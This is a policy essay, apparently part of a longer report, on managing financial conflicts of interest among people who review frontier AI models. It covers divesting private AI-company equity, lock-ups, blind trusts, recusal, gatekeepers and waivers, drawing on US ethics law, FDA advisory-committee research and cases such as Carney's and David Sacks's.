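As a special government employee, the same reviewer would owe the whole $809,000 for the year of the sale, because section 1043 expressly excludes special government employees from its definition of an eligible person. Congress may have reasonably wanted to stop wealthy people from taking a few days of advisory work to defer tax on a fortune. But section 208 applies to these advisers too, so they can be prosecuted over the same shares without getting the same help to sell them. METR's staff and the members of a company's review board cannot use the certificate either, because they do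 not work for the government.

The certificate also doesn't help an employee find a buyer or override a company's refusal to allow a sale. Under federal ethics rules, an agency that orders an employee to sell normally allows no more than 90 days, with extensions only for unusual hardship. A former OpenAI employee who had just missed a tender offer could wait ten months for the next one, and would have to stay out of matters affecting OpenAI in the meantime.

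### What a stock market listing changes

Anthropic's listing removed most of these obstacles, but its former staff still have to wait. The offering was 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. Each of the seven co-founders sold about $280 million of stock at that price, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026), and theirs were the only existing shares in the offering. Other holders had to sell on the open market, where the first trade on 19 November was at $111.50.

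MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reported that the final prospectus allowed non-founder directors and officers, and current and former employees and consultants, to sell a combined total of up to 315 million shares from that first day. That was 10% of their locked-up shares. According to Novaknown, employees can sell another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 results. MarketWatch reported that those sales can begin on the second full trading day after the results. More shares unlock over the next year.

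Other holders can sell on different dates. Larger ones can sell a first 1.8% on 15 December, while the founders must wait about 180 days to sell 29%. Earlier news reports are a poor guide to these dates. In August, The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day* reported only that the company was weighing a lock-up longer than the customary 180 days. An appointing body should use the final prospectus and ask the candidate which group they belong to.

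A former Anthropic employee with 20,000 ordinary shares and no options could have sold 2,000 on the first day. If the next release also covers former staff, they could sell another 7,000 in early 2027. Until then they would hold 18,000 shares, worth about $1.47 million at the 24 November closing price of $81.91. At that price, the $15,000 exemption for listed shares would cover only 183 of them.

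They also bear any change in the share price while they cannot sell. Between the first trade and 24 November, those 18,000 shares lost about $533,000 of their value on paper, a fall of 27% that was unrelated to any review. Lock-up agreements usually forbid holders from hedging against such losses.

An appointing body may be able to shorten the wait. The banks that run an offering can usually release a holder from the lock-up early, and the company can do the same if the restriction comes from its own equity plan. The restrictions at Anthropic cover about 15.5 billion shares, so letting one reviewer sell 18,000 would not affect the market. The company would have to treat every reviewer alike, for the same reason as with a buyback.

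If nobody grants a release, the reviewer can give a broker written instructions to sell each batch of shares as soon as the lock-up allows. US rules on these preset plans require the person to have no inside information when they sign and to wait at least 30 days before the first sale, so the reviewer has to set up the plan before the review starts. The plan stops them from timing their sales around a finding, but the conflict lasts until the last batch is sold.

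### Burns, Hogarth and Kratsios

In April 2026 the US Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models for the government. Burns gave up Anthropic equity and moved across the country to take the post, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, but officials reportedly pushed him out after four days. The Washington Post reported that the White House was concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration over military use of its models.

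The Commerce Department gave a different account in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), saying it had chosen Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, as the center's next director. Burns was still going through onboarding at the time. A department official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

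On either account, giving up the equity did not secure the job. If the White House was concerned about his past employer, selling or donating the shares could not have resolved that. Giving them up probably also cost him a lot of money, given how much Anthropic's share price rose that spring.

An appointing body can avoid repeating this by delaying divestiture until it has settled every other possible objection, including political ones, and has final approval from whoever can block the appointment. The candidate can sign the papers to sell or surrender the equity in advance, provided they take effect only when the appointment does. The appointee could still be dismissed four days later, so the body should also promise a minimum term or a payment for early removal.

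Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor, had invested in dozens of AI startups, including Anthropic, when the UK government put him in charge of its Foundation Model Taskforce in June 2023. The taskforce, which later became the UK AI Security Institute, was to study foundation models, which are large general-purpose AI systems. The government said he had agreed to steps to deal with the conflicts of interest. These reportedly included selling his personal stakes in companies that build foundation models.

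Hogarth was also a partner at Plural, a venture capital firm that invests in technology startups. A partner can sell shares they own personally but cannot sell a fund's investments alone. A partner's right to part of the fund's profits can also last ten years or more. For a candidate like this, the body needs a list of what the fund owns so it can decide which companies the person must stay away from.

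Michael Kratsios was managing director of Scale AI, a private company that sells training data and model testing to AI developers, before the Senate confirmed him in March 2025 as director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Nominees for such posts publish their holdings and sign an ethics agreement that sets out what they will sell and by when. As a full-time official, Kratsios was also eligible for a certificate of divestiture, which an outside expert advising the same office for ten days could not have received.

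Scale's later history shows how much the date of an exit can matter. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of the company in a deal that valued it at about $29 billion, roughly double its valuation a year earlier. Scale passed the money on to its shareholders and other holders of vested equity. Anyone who gave up Scale equity in March 2025 to enter government would have missed that payment.

### Who should bear the cost

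A reviewer who sells at a fair price loses less than it may seem. Someone who receives $4.45 million for equity worth $4.45 million has lost nothing that day. They pay tax sooner than they would have chosen to, and they give up any later gain along with the risk of a later loss. Some of the people who sold Anthropic shares in its spring tender offer must have regretted it by the end of May. Those who bought at the first trade in November had a loss within a week.

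An appointing body should not compensate reviewers for gains they miss by selling or giving up their shares. The compensation would have to rise with the share price, so the reviewer would again have a conflict of interest.

Forfeiture is much harder to ask for. The example reviewer would give up $4.45 million for a $30,000 fee. A few people would do it out of conviction, and others could afford to because they are already rich, but most would decline. The body would end up choosing among people with little equity or a lot of other wealth, neither of which has much to do with their ability to judge a model.

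The company can best solve the problem, because its own restrictions cause most of it. In the agreement that gives the body access to its models, the company could promise to buy back, within 30 days and at the last tender price, the shares of any reviewer the body appoints. Doing this for a dozen people like the example reviewer would cost $53.4 million, less than 1% of what OpenAI spent on its own shares in August.

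Reviewers would receive large payments from the company just before judging it, which would look bad and might make a reviewer feel some gratitude. But they would be selling property they had already earned, at a price neither side could change, and the company could not refuse to pay someone it disliked. The body should publish the arrangement. If a small developer does not have the cash, it should waive its right of first refusal and let the reviewer sell to any lawful buyer.

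The review body should pay for the lawyer, the tax adviser and any appraisal, since these costs arise only because of the appointment. It has no reason to pay the capital gains tax, which the reviewer would probably have owed eventually. But Congress could let reviewers defer that tax by opening section 1043 to special government employees who review frontier models. It could require a minimum period of service, perhaps 60 working days, to keep out people who only want the deferral.

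If a company will neither buy the shares nor let anyone else buy them, the candidate should not have to forfeit them. The body can still interview the candidate about which records and tests to request, and appoint someone else to judge the model.

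## Placing the shares in a blind trust

A candidate who cannot sell their shares may offer to put them in a blind trust instead. An independent trustee then manages the investments without consulting the owner. The owner keeps the profits but gradually stops knowing which investments produce them. The Congressional Research Service's *The Use of Blind Trusts By Federal Officials* explains that the trust becomes blind only as the trustee sells the original assets and buys new ones.

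A blind trust can work well for an official with shares in forty listed companies. After a year, the official may know that the trustee has sold thirty of them, but not what it bought instead. A blind trust works much less well for a technical reviewer whose only large investment is in one private company, because the trustee may be unable to sell the shares.

### What a US trust must do to qualify

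US conflict-of-interest law gives special treatment only to a qualified blind trust, which the official's ethics office (OGE in the executive branch) must approve before anyone signs it. The U.S. Code's *Contents of reports* sets the main requirements, including that the trustee cannot be a relative, business partner or past employee of the owner. The statute allows a lawyer or an accountant to serve, but under the regulation in the eCFR, OGE normally accepts only a bank or investment advisory firm in which no individual owns more than 10%.

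The owner and the trustee may communicate only in limited ways. The owner can ask for cash or express a general preference, such as income over growth, but cannot suggest an industry. OGE must approve every message in advance. The trustee reports the trust's total value each quarter and its income each year, without naming any investment. An owner who deliberately seeks forbidden information, or a trustee who deliberately reveals it, can face a civil penalty of up to $10,000.

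Every asset placed in the trust must be free of restrictions on its sale, unless the U.S. Office of Government Ethics (OGE) expressly approves them. OGE's *Model Qualified Blind Trust Provisions* (2025) include a schedule in which the owner must describe any restriction. An owner of private AI shares would have to describe the company's right to refuse a sale. OGE could approve that restriction, but the trustee would then lack the power to sell the shares freely, which the trust is meant to provide. The Senate Select Committee on Ethics' *Qualified Blind Trusts and Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) advises senators and their staff that business organizations are usually poor assets for a blind trust, because the trustee cannot fully manage and control them.

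Few officials use these trusts. The U.S. Office of Government Ethics' *The Qualified Trust Program* warns that they can be burdensome and expensive, and that they generally don't suit people with moderate holdings or people whose duties focus on a few industries. A government reviewer of frontier models has a very narrow focus. Reviewers outside government cannot get a qualified trust, though a lawyer could draft an ordinary trust for them on similar terms.

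### Why the original shares still count

Under the same statute, an asset that an official puts into a blind trust still counts as the official's financial interest, including for section 208, until the trustee reports that it has sold the whole holding or that the remainder is worth less than $1,000. Investments the trustee buys later do not count, because the official doesn't know about them.

At $180 a share, the example reviewer's holding would have to fall from 20,000 shares to five before the reviewer could judge the company's model. Even if the trustee sold 19,000 shares in a single day, the remaining 1,000 would disqualify the reviewer.

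### What the owner can work out

As with a sale, the company usually has to consent before the shares can move into the trust. The example reviewer's non-transferable options would stay outside it.

After the shares are placed in the trust, the reviewer can still work out whether the trustee has sold them. Suppose the trustee reports a total value of $3.6 million, and a funding round then raises the share price by half. If the next quarterly report gives a total of $5.4 million, the trustee has almost certainly kept every share.

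The reviewer will also know when the trustee had a chance to sell. Newspapers cover the large tender offers, and former colleagues talk about them. If the company goes public, its prospectus gives the dates on which each group of holders may sell. The trustee does not have to announce a partial sale, but it must give the owner enough information to file a tax return. If the trustee sold 8,000 shares at $180 each that had cost $10 each, the trust would report a gain of $1.36 million, and the reviewer could use that figure to estimate how many shares were sold.

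### The example reviewer's trust over four years

Suppose the company and OGE both agree to the trust, and the trustee sells as much as it can in the same tender offers as before. Each offer lets it sell 40% of the remaining shares at $180 a share. The first offer comes five months after the trust starts, and another follows every ten months.

| End of year | Tender offers so far | Original shares left | Value |
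|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12,000 | $2.16 million |
| 2 | 2 | 7,200 | $1.30 million |
| 3 | 4 | 2,592 | $467,000 |
| 4 | 5 | 1,555 | $280,000 |

By the end of the fourth year, most of the trust's money is in investments the reviewer cannot identify, but the reviewer is still not allowed to judge the company's models. At this rate, the holding would not fall to five shares or fewer until after the seventeenth offer, more than 13 years after the first. The reviewer could have sold the same number of shares in the same offers without a trust, so the trust has not shortened the conflict.

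A stock market listing would help much more. Once the lock-up ended, the trustee could sell all the shares within days, and the trust would become truly blind. But the reviewer could then also sell the shares directly and buy an index fund, without paying a trustee.

The reviewer can also get the shares back. Under OGE's model agreement, the owner can end the trust on leaving office or revoke it earlier, and the trustee then returns whatever it still holds. Someone appointed for a three-week review would expect to own the shares again soon after submitting the report.

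### The diversified trust

US law offers a second type, the qualified diversified trust, in which even the original assets do not count as conflicts. The owner has to put in a diversified portfolio, with no more than 5% of the total in any one company and 20% in any one sector. Each security must have a published daily price, and none may come from a company with substantial activities in the official's main area of work.

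The example reviewer's shares fail all of these tests. Even if the company went public, $3.6 million of its stock would be 5% of a portfolio only if the portfolio were worth $72 million. The stock would still be ineligible because the reviewer works mainly in the company's industry.

### Blind trusts for British ministers

The UK manages ministers' interests through a code of conduct and an independent adviser instead of a detailed statute. The UK Government's *Ministerial Code* (2024) has a chapter on private interests, and the official list of those interests has a category for blind trusts and blind management arrangements, according to the Independent Adviser on Ministers' Interests. In a blind management arrangement, an independent manager runs the investments without telling the minister, but ownership does not pass to a trustee. This might suit private shares slightly better, since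 a company has less reason to object if the legal owner stays the same, but it doesn't make the shares any easier for the manager to sell.

Spotlight on Corruption (2023), a British campaign group, counted 16 disclosed blind trusts in David Cameron's cabinet, eight under Theresa May, five under Boris Johnson and ten under Rishi Sunak, including some that ministers were still setting up. The group has also called for detailed official guidance, monitoring of whether ministers follow the rules, and more routine sale of ministers' holdings.

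Editions of the British Ministerial Code from the 2000s warned that a blind trust would normally be useful only for a widely spread portfolio, and that people could assume a minister still knew its contents for some time after setting it up. A review body should likewise assume that a trust would not normally be useful for a reviewer with one large holding.

### Mark Carney's private shares

Mark Carney put shares in Stripe, a private payments company on whose board he had served, into a blind trust shortly before becoming Canada's prime minister in March 2025. His earlier assets also included stock options and deferred share units from his former employer, the investment group Brookfield, according to iNFOnews' *Carney’s ethics filing reveals details of conflict of interest screen on Brookfield*. The official disclosure gave no values, but Ricochet reported that the Brookfield options alone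 were worth $6.8 million at the end of 2024.

A Brookfield executive told a parliamentary committee that deferred share units are not actual shares and pay out according to the share price when they mature (openparliament.ca). A trustee may therefore have to wait for the payout, even though Brookfield is listed. A reviewer whose stock units depend on a future listing would have much the same problem.

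In addition to the trust, the ethics commissioner and Carney agreed on a screen. Under it, the prime minister's chief of staff and Canada's top civil servant keep matters involving Brookfield, Stripe and companies those firms own or control away from him. Carney can still take part in decisions that affect those companies as members of a broad class. His chief of staff told the House of Commons that the commissioner considered the trust and the screen together the right measure.

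The commissioner acknowledged that Carney knew what he had put in the trust and could profit from decisions that raised its value, according to testimony summarized in the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics' *Review of the Conflict of Interest Act* (2026). The trustee might have sold some of the holdings since, but outsiders could not tell. So the trust took the investment decisions away from Carney, and the screen dealt with the remaining conflict.

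The committee recommended that future prime ministers sell such assets within 60 days, because putting them in a blind trust is not true divestment. Carney's Liberal Party published a dissenting opinion. The ethics commissioners of Ontario and Quebec had told the committee they had seen no evidence that trusts fail, and Ontario's wanted such evidence before Parliament made sales compulsory. But this kind of failure is hard to see. A minister may not notice that they slightly favour a company whose shares they remember owning, and a regulator who checks the trustee's records would find nothing wrong.

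Daniel Greenberg, the UK's Parliamentary Commissioner for Standards, told the committee he thought the right remedy depended on how much the assets are worth and how much of the person's wealth they make up. By that test, a blind trust is a poor remedy for most former AI company staff with private shares.

The screen is also more practical for a prime minister than for a technical reviewer. Carney can run a government while other people handle matters involving Stripe, but a reviewer hired to judge one company's model would have no work left if they had to stay out of that company's affairs.

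### What a trust can still do

A trustee can make decisions that would look bad if the reviewer made them. Under OGE's model agreement, the trustee votes the shares and decides when to sell them. The votes hardly matter for 20,000 shares in a company with billions of shares, though a founder's could. The timing of sales matters more. A reviewer who turns down a tender offer while testing a model may seem to know that the results are good, and one who sells may seem to know that they are bad. If a trustee who has seen none of the results makes the decision, nobody can reasonably draw either conclusion.

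The most useful addition is a standing instruction to sell the shares at the first opportunity. Without one, a trustee who expects the price to rise might keep them, which could benefit the reviewer financially but would prolong the conflict. Andrew Stark, a political scientist, suggested a similar arrangement to the Canadian committee. Under his proposal, the trustee would have to sell and reinvest the assets, and the official would stay out of matters involving each asset until it was sold.

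In a US qualified trust, the owner may direct the trustee to sell all of an asset originally placed in the trust only when duties the owner took on later have created a conflict. The example reviewer knows about the conflict before being appointed, so OGE would have to approve the instruction to sell as a departure from its model trust agreement. An ordinary trust would probably work just as well, because the original shares count as a conflict in either kind.

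A review body can ask for these terms:

1. The trustee sells as many shares as it can in every tender offer, company buyback or selling period after a listing. It accepts the price on offer, with no minimum.
2. It puts the proceeds in a diversified fund or government bonds.
3. It tells the reviewer and the body after each sale how many shares are left. Keeping this secret would serve no purpose, since the reviewer already knows what went in and needs to know when the conflict ends.
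4. The reviewer cannot cancel the instruction or take back unsold shares until an agreed date after the report is published, perhaps a year.
5. The company sends offer documents straight to the trustee and gives it the same chance to sell as any other former employee.

As with a broker's preset selling plan, the reviewer should sign the trust agreement before receiving any confidential material. The body should pay the trustee's fees, as the Canadian government does for its officials.

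A blind trust is worth setting up for a reviewer who will serve on a review board for several years, during which the company may hold several tender offers or list its shares, but it is a waste of money for a single review that ends before the next chance to sell. In either case, the reviewer must stay out of the company's reviews until the trustee has sold the last share and the reviewer has disposed of any options left outside the trust.

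## Recusing the reviewer or granting a waiver

A reviewer who still holds equity when a review begins must either stay out of it (recusal) or get written permission to take part (a waiver). Recusal is usually the first remedy people propose, because neither the company nor the reviewer has to give anything up. But the review body loses an expert, and a careless recusal can leave the reviewer with indirect influence. For instance, a former employee who never opens the company's file could still affect its review by helping to choose a test that the body runs on every developer's models.

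### Writing the recusal

A promise to "step aside whenever I have a conflict" lets the reviewer decide each time whether there is one. The body should settle this in writing before the first review. For the example reviewer, whose shares and options are in a developer called Company A here, the terms could be:

| Point to settle | Too vague | Clear enough to enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Company | "Companies I have an interest in" | Company A, its parent and every company that either controls |
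| Matters | "Decisions about Company A" | Choosing tests, seeing results, discussing findings, drafting, editing and voting |
| Rivals | No mention | Reviews of Companies B and C, which are A's direct rivals |
| Standards | "General policy is fine" | Any standard that would apply to Company A's current or next model |
| End date | "While the conflict lasts" | The day the body confirms in writing that the reviewer has no shares or options left |

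The recusal covers rivals because a reviewer with equity in Company A could gain or lose money from a harsh finding about Company B. The finding could send Company B's customers to Company A. It could also hurt Company A if it is alarming enough to lead to tighter rules for all developers. The body should name the rivals, or its members will argue about whether, for example, a firm that sells tutoring software competes with one that sells coding tools.

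Recusal is harder to decide for industry-wide standards. For example, the body might be deciding whether every frontier model needs 10 or 30 days of testing before release. The longer period would delay Company A's next model by 20 days, much as an unfavorable review might, so the reviewer should not take part in the decision. The reviewer could still help write a guide to AI for small businesses. Section 208 gives a US agency less choice about which matters require recusal.

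The evaluator Apollo Research has a narrower rule. It recuses anyone it considers to have a financial interest in an organization from evaluating that organization. The rule sets no minimum, so a single share appears to count. But an Apollo employee with shares in one developer could apparently still test a rival's model. Apollo can apply the rule fairly easily because it can give the work to another employee, which a board with a fixed membership can't do.

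### Keeping the reviewer out

A recusal works better when a gatekeeper intercepts the company's business before it reaches the recused person. Under the Department of the Interior's *Guidelines for Gatekeepers*, the gatekeeper learns the names of the people and organizations that the recusal covers, screens the official's messages and passes covered matters to another employee. For a model review, the gatekeeper should also know the code names of unreleased models, since a message headed with one might otherwise get through.

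The gatekeeper should not work for the reviewer. One of the two gatekeepers in Mark Carney's conflict-of-interest screen is his chief of staff, who has to withhold papers from their boss.

Screening messages achieves little if the reviewer can still open the shared drive. On the day the recusal takes effect, the body should remove the reviewer's access to the company's files, test results, chat channels and meeting recordings, and check that the internal search tool no longer shows them to the reviewer. It should also tell colleagues about the recusal, because in a small team information is most likely to leak through casual conversation.

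The gatekeeper then logs each use of the recusal, noting the date, the matter, what they redirected and who took it over. The minutes should show when the reviewer left and rejoined a meeting. If the body has reviewed Company A three times in a year and the log is empty, the recusal has probably not been working.

### Answering questions without judging the answers

A review body can still use some of a recused expert's knowledge by following the ethics-board rule, under which the expert answers factual questions but does not deliberate or vote.

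The FDA may let a guest speaker with a financial conflict present information to its advisory committees, the panels of outside experts that advise it on new drugs, without a formal waiver. The speaker must acknowledge the interest at the meeting. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described this practice in *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026). At 17 meetings of the committees that review opioids, 15 of the 22 guest speakers made statements about their financial interests.

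Testimony to drug advisory committees gives a reason to keep such experts to narrow questions. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* and found that the odds of testifying in a drug's favor were 3.0 to 6.1 times as high for members of the public with financial ties as for other speakers. Some of that gap must come from who attends, because drug companies pay for some speakers' travel. An expert whom the body chooses itself is a better witness, but still has an interest in how the facts come across.

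The body can ask a conflicted expert factual questions, such as "How many people check a safety test before the company approves it?", but should not ask for judgments, such as "Is that enough?" It should send its questions in writing and keep the answers with the review file. Because the expert can mislead by leaving something out, the body should also put the same questions to a second former employee, if it can find one, and check the answers against the company's records. A US agency would probably have to invite the expert as an outside guest instead of appointing them.

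### How recusals can empty a small board

Suppose a nine-member review board needs a quorum of five to make a decision. Two members hold shares in Company A, two in Company B and one in Company C. The other four hold none. The number who can take part depends on whether shares in a competitor count as a conflict of interest.

| What the board is reviewing | Members left if only that company's holders step aside | Members left if competitors' shares also count |
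|---|---|---|
| Company A's model | 7 | 4 |
| Company B's model | 7 | 4 |
| Company C's model | 8 | 4 |
| A testing standard for all three | 4 | 4 |

Under the broader rule, the board can't review any of the three companies. The narrower rule lets it review their models but not set a standard that binds all of them. It also allows three of the seven members reviewing Company A to own part of a competitor, which means they might gain from a harsh finding. They would need only one more vote for a majority.

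If the member with shares in Company C sells them, the broader rule leaves exactly five eligible members, so one absence cancels the meeting. If each member attends 90% of meetings, all five will be there only 59% of the time. With seven eligible members, at least five will attend 97% of the time.

Appointing three alternates with no equity in any developer would bring the number of eligible members back to seven. This is better than cutting the quorum to four, because then three people could decide whether a frontier model is safe to release. The appointing body can plan for alternates only if it asks about holdings before it fills the board. The five shareholders are probably the members who have worked at a frontier company, so at least one alternate should be a former employee who has already sold all their equity.

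### How conflicted experts voted at the FDA

Recusing reviewers is easier to justify if conflicts of interest change how they vote. Nobody appears to have tested this with technical reviewers of AI, but researchers have studied it in FDA advisory committees for two decades.

Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, reviewed transcripts of 221 drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one member or voting consultant declared a conflict. Committee members stayed away because of a conflict in only about 1% of cases. For each of 76 meetings about a particular drug, the researchers recounted one yes-or-no vote without the conflicted voters.

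Excluding conflicted voters made the count less favorable to the drug at 31 meetings, more favorable at eight and unchanged at four. The remaining meetings had no conflicted voters. The result did not flip at any meeting. For example, if a committee backs a drug by ten votes to three, and four of the ten have conflicts, the recount is six to three, still in the drug's favor. The 31 meetings are weak evidence of bias because most votes favored the drug, so removing almost any group of voters would have narrowed the margin.

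A second test compared voters at the same meeting. Those with any conflict were 10% more likely to support the drug than those without one. Oddly, the effect was clearest among people with ties to a competitor, who were 20% more likely to support it. The researchers found no significant effect for ties to the drug's own maker, but they had only 11 usable meetings. They suggested that the FDA might have screened out the worst conflicts with the maker, or that people with any industry tie might view industry more favorably in general.

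Committee members with conflicts of interest can decide the outcome of a vote. In 2005 a committee voted on whether three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors should stay on the market. Members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes to keep the drugs on the market, compared with 56% among members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended withdrawing two of the three drugs.

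Pham-Kanter's much larger study, *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), covered 1,379 members who cast 15,739 votes at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only ties were to the company seeking approval had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favor as members with no ties. If a member with no ties would vote yes 60% of the time, a member tied only to that company would do so about 69% of the time. For members who also had ties to its competitors, the odds ratio was 1.16, which was too small to distinguish from chance.

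The biggest effect was among FDA committee members who sat on an advisory board for only the company under review. Their odds of voting in its favor were almost five times as high, enough to raise a 60% chance of a favorable vote to 88%. Members who owned part of only that company also tended to vote more favorably, according to the journal's press release, Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014). Ownership made up a quarter of all the conflicts.

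Later work has not settled the matter. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found a weak link between conflicts and votes for approval when they used the FDA's narrow measure of a conflict, but a link with votes against approval when they used a broader one. Members' expertise influenced their votes more than conflicts did. Gentilini and colleagues also judged the evidence on members' votes mixed.

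All these studies are observational. A company may hire an expert who already likes its drug, in which case that opinion explains both the financial tie and the vote.

A board can probably tolerate one biased vote. If the two holders of Company A's shares each became 9 percentage points more likely to approve its model, together they would add less than a fifth of an approval vote on average. But this reasoning doesn't apply to a three-person team that designs the tests, because one member can decide which dangers the team looks for, whereas an FDA committee votes on trials that others have already designed and run.

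The experts' investments were also far smaller than the example reviewer's. In the years Lurie and colleagues studied, the FDA automatically excluded anyone with more than $100,000 invested in an affected company, or with more than 15% of their net worth in such investments. The example reviewer's $4.45 million is more than 44 times the $100,000 limit. Most of the experts could presumably also have sold their stock quickly, and few had earned it as employees.

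Despite Pham-Kanter's result for people with several ties, a body should not let a reviewer keep OpenAI shares just because they also own Anthropic shares. Owning both might make the reviewer more even-handed between the companies, but both holdings could lose value if a review leads to stricter rules for the whole industry. The advisory-board result is more useful because it suggests that working closely with a company may matter more than owning shares in it. This is another reason to pair a former employee with an outsider, even when the former employee no longer owns shares.

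### The two US waivers

US law allows two kinds of individual waiver from section 208. Under section 208(b)(1), the agency decides that the interest is, in the words of *5 C.F.R. Subpart C*, "not so substantial as to be deemed likely to affect the integrity" of the person's services. Under section 208(b)(3), the interest may be substantial, but the agency certifies that its need for the person outweighs the potential conflict.

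Section 2640.302 of the Code of Federal Regulations limits the second kind of waiver to special government employees who serve on, or are being considered for, a committee under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which governs formal panels of outside advisers. An expert whom an agency hires directly to test a model doesn't sit on such a panel and can get only the first kind. If the example reviewer's equity is most of their wealth, no careful official could call it insubstantial, as the first kind requires, but the same person could make a case for the second kind if they served on a formal advisory committee.

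In both cases the agency must consult OGE first when practicable, and send it a copy of the waiver.

The FDA uses waivers sparingly. GAO counted 2,566 invitations to members of the FDA's non-opioid drug committees between June 2018 and September 2024. These led to 123 recusals and 51 waivers, a waiver rate of about 2%. Almost half of the waivers went to the cancer drug committee. The FDA granted one waiver across 17 opioid committee meetings, to a member who held $25,000 to $50,000 of stock in two competing firms. The stock made up less than 5% of the member's investments, excluding real estate, and the agency found that it needed the member's expertise.

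Cancer medicine has far more specialists than frontier AI, so an AI review body might need waivers more often. But Lurie and colleagues noted that seven of the 16 committees they studied kept the share of attendees with conflicts to a fifth or less. They thought this suggested that an agency can find experts without conflicts if it tries hard enough.

### The Sacks waivers

The best-known waivers in AI policy went to David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025. He was a special government employee and kept his position at Craft Ventures, the investment firm he co-founded. He advised on policy rather than reviewing models, but his waivers show how much a waiver's wording can matter.

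The first waiver, dated 5 March 2025, covered crypto. Weiss (2025) reported that Sacks and his firm had already sold more than $200 million of crypto holdings, of which at least $85 million was his own. The remaining holdings were mostly private stakes that were hard to sell. In a letter released by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren noted that the White House put these stakes at under 3.8% of his investment assets and relied on section 208(b)(1).

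A percentage means little without the total. For someone with $1 billion invested, 3.8% is $38 million. The FDA made a similar argument about its committee member, whose stock was worth at most $50,000. Warren asked for the value of Sacks's total investments, which the public could not check.

The wording The Lever quoted from the waiver covers only "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry", although The Lever called it a blanket waiver. Under that wording, Sacks could help write rules for the industry but could not decide a case about one company. The limit is useful, but an industry-wide rule can still be very valuable to one firm. The New York Times' *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025) cited BitGo, which works with issuers of stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to keep a constant price. Craft owned 7.8% of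 BitGo when Sacks promoted a law on stablecoins, and BitGo advertised its service as a good fit for the new rules. Sacks's spokeswoman said the law contained no specific benefit for BitGo.

The second waiver covered AI. The Times also dated it to March, but the White House didn't post it until June. That month, Axios (2025) reported that Sacks was selling his stakes in companies such as xAI and Meta. According to the Times, he kept 449 investments with ties to AI, either directly or through Craft. The filings classed 11 as AI interests and the other 438 as software or hardware companies, although 41 of the companies had "AI" in their names. The waiver acknowledged that many of the software companies were likely to use AI in their core business at some point.

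Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" in Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). She said they lacked rigorous, objective analysis and likened them to a presidential pardon granted in advance.

The White House replied that Sacks had sold or begun to sell over 99% of his holdings in companies that could raise a concern. It said he had stayed out of matters affecting his finances until he sold the conflicting interests or received a waiver. Sacks said the job had cost him a lot of money and that OGE had approved the waivers.

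The defense has some merit. Nearly every software company now uses some AI, so a strict definition would cover most of a technology investor's portfolio. The Times counted investments without knowing their value, and hundreds of small stakes may be worth less than the few large ones he sold. But the 99% figure depends on which companies the White House thought could raise a concern. If it left out companies it classed as ordinary software, he could keep hundreds of those stakes without changing the percentage. The crypto waiver, as Warren quoted it, recorded only that OGE had been consulted and that the decision belonged to the White House, which is weaker than OGE approval.

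A waiver from the previous administration was easier to check. It let Andrew Slavitt, a temporary White House adviser on COVID-19, work on the pandemic response even if that work affected several companies, including three connected with the investment firm Town Hall Ventures. The White House (2023) names the companies in a list of waivers and notes that he could not take part in matters in which they were a party or represented one.

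Sacks has since left the post. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of the administration, lists him as co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers.

### What a defensible waiver states

When an AI review body outside government grants a waiver, it is simply giving a written reason for accepting a conflict, so the reason has to be good enough to convince someone who dislikes the result. The body should finish the waiver before the reviewer sees any confidential material, and it should contain:

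1. **The holding.** The company's name, the number and type of shares and options, their value at the last tender price, and roughly what part of the reviewer's wealth they make up. A percentage alone is not enough.
2. **The matter.** One named review or standard. A waiver for "AI policy" would cover almost anything the body does.
3. **The role.** What the reviewer may do, and what they may not. They should never have a veto or be the only person who understands a test.
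4. **The search for someone else.** How many unconflicted people the body approached, what each lacked, and why a team of two or three could not fill the gap.
5. **The reason the reviewer still owns the equity.** This includes any tender offer they turned down.
6. **The safeguard.** A person with no holdings repeats the most important tests and can add a dissent to the report.
7. **The decision-maker.** Someone who did not recruit the reviewer signs the waiver and attaches the ethics adviser's own opinion, so that nobody has to guess whether the adviser agreed.
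8. **The end.** The waiver lapses when the review finishes, or earlier if the reviewer gets a new grant, a job offer or a chance to sell.

On the nine-member board, the member with shares in Company C might qualify for a waiver. Suppose the board is reviewing Company A under the broader rule, and the member holds 100 private shares worth $18,000, about 1% of their wealth. If a harsh finding about Company A raised Company C's share price by 5%, the member would gain $900. Suppose also that two alternates are ill and the third used to work on the model under review. A waiver would then bring the board from four eligible members to the five it needs.

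The example reviewer should not get a waiver to judge Company A's model. This person has far more at stake, and the board can learn most of what the reviewer knows by sending written questions.

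## Disclosing a conflict that remains

If a person with equity contributes to a review, either under a waiver or by answering factual questions, the review body should tell readers about the equity so that they can give less weight to the parts it may have affected. Having to publish the details can also prevent weak appointments, because a body that would be embarrassed to publish a candidate's holdings has a good reason to choose someone else.

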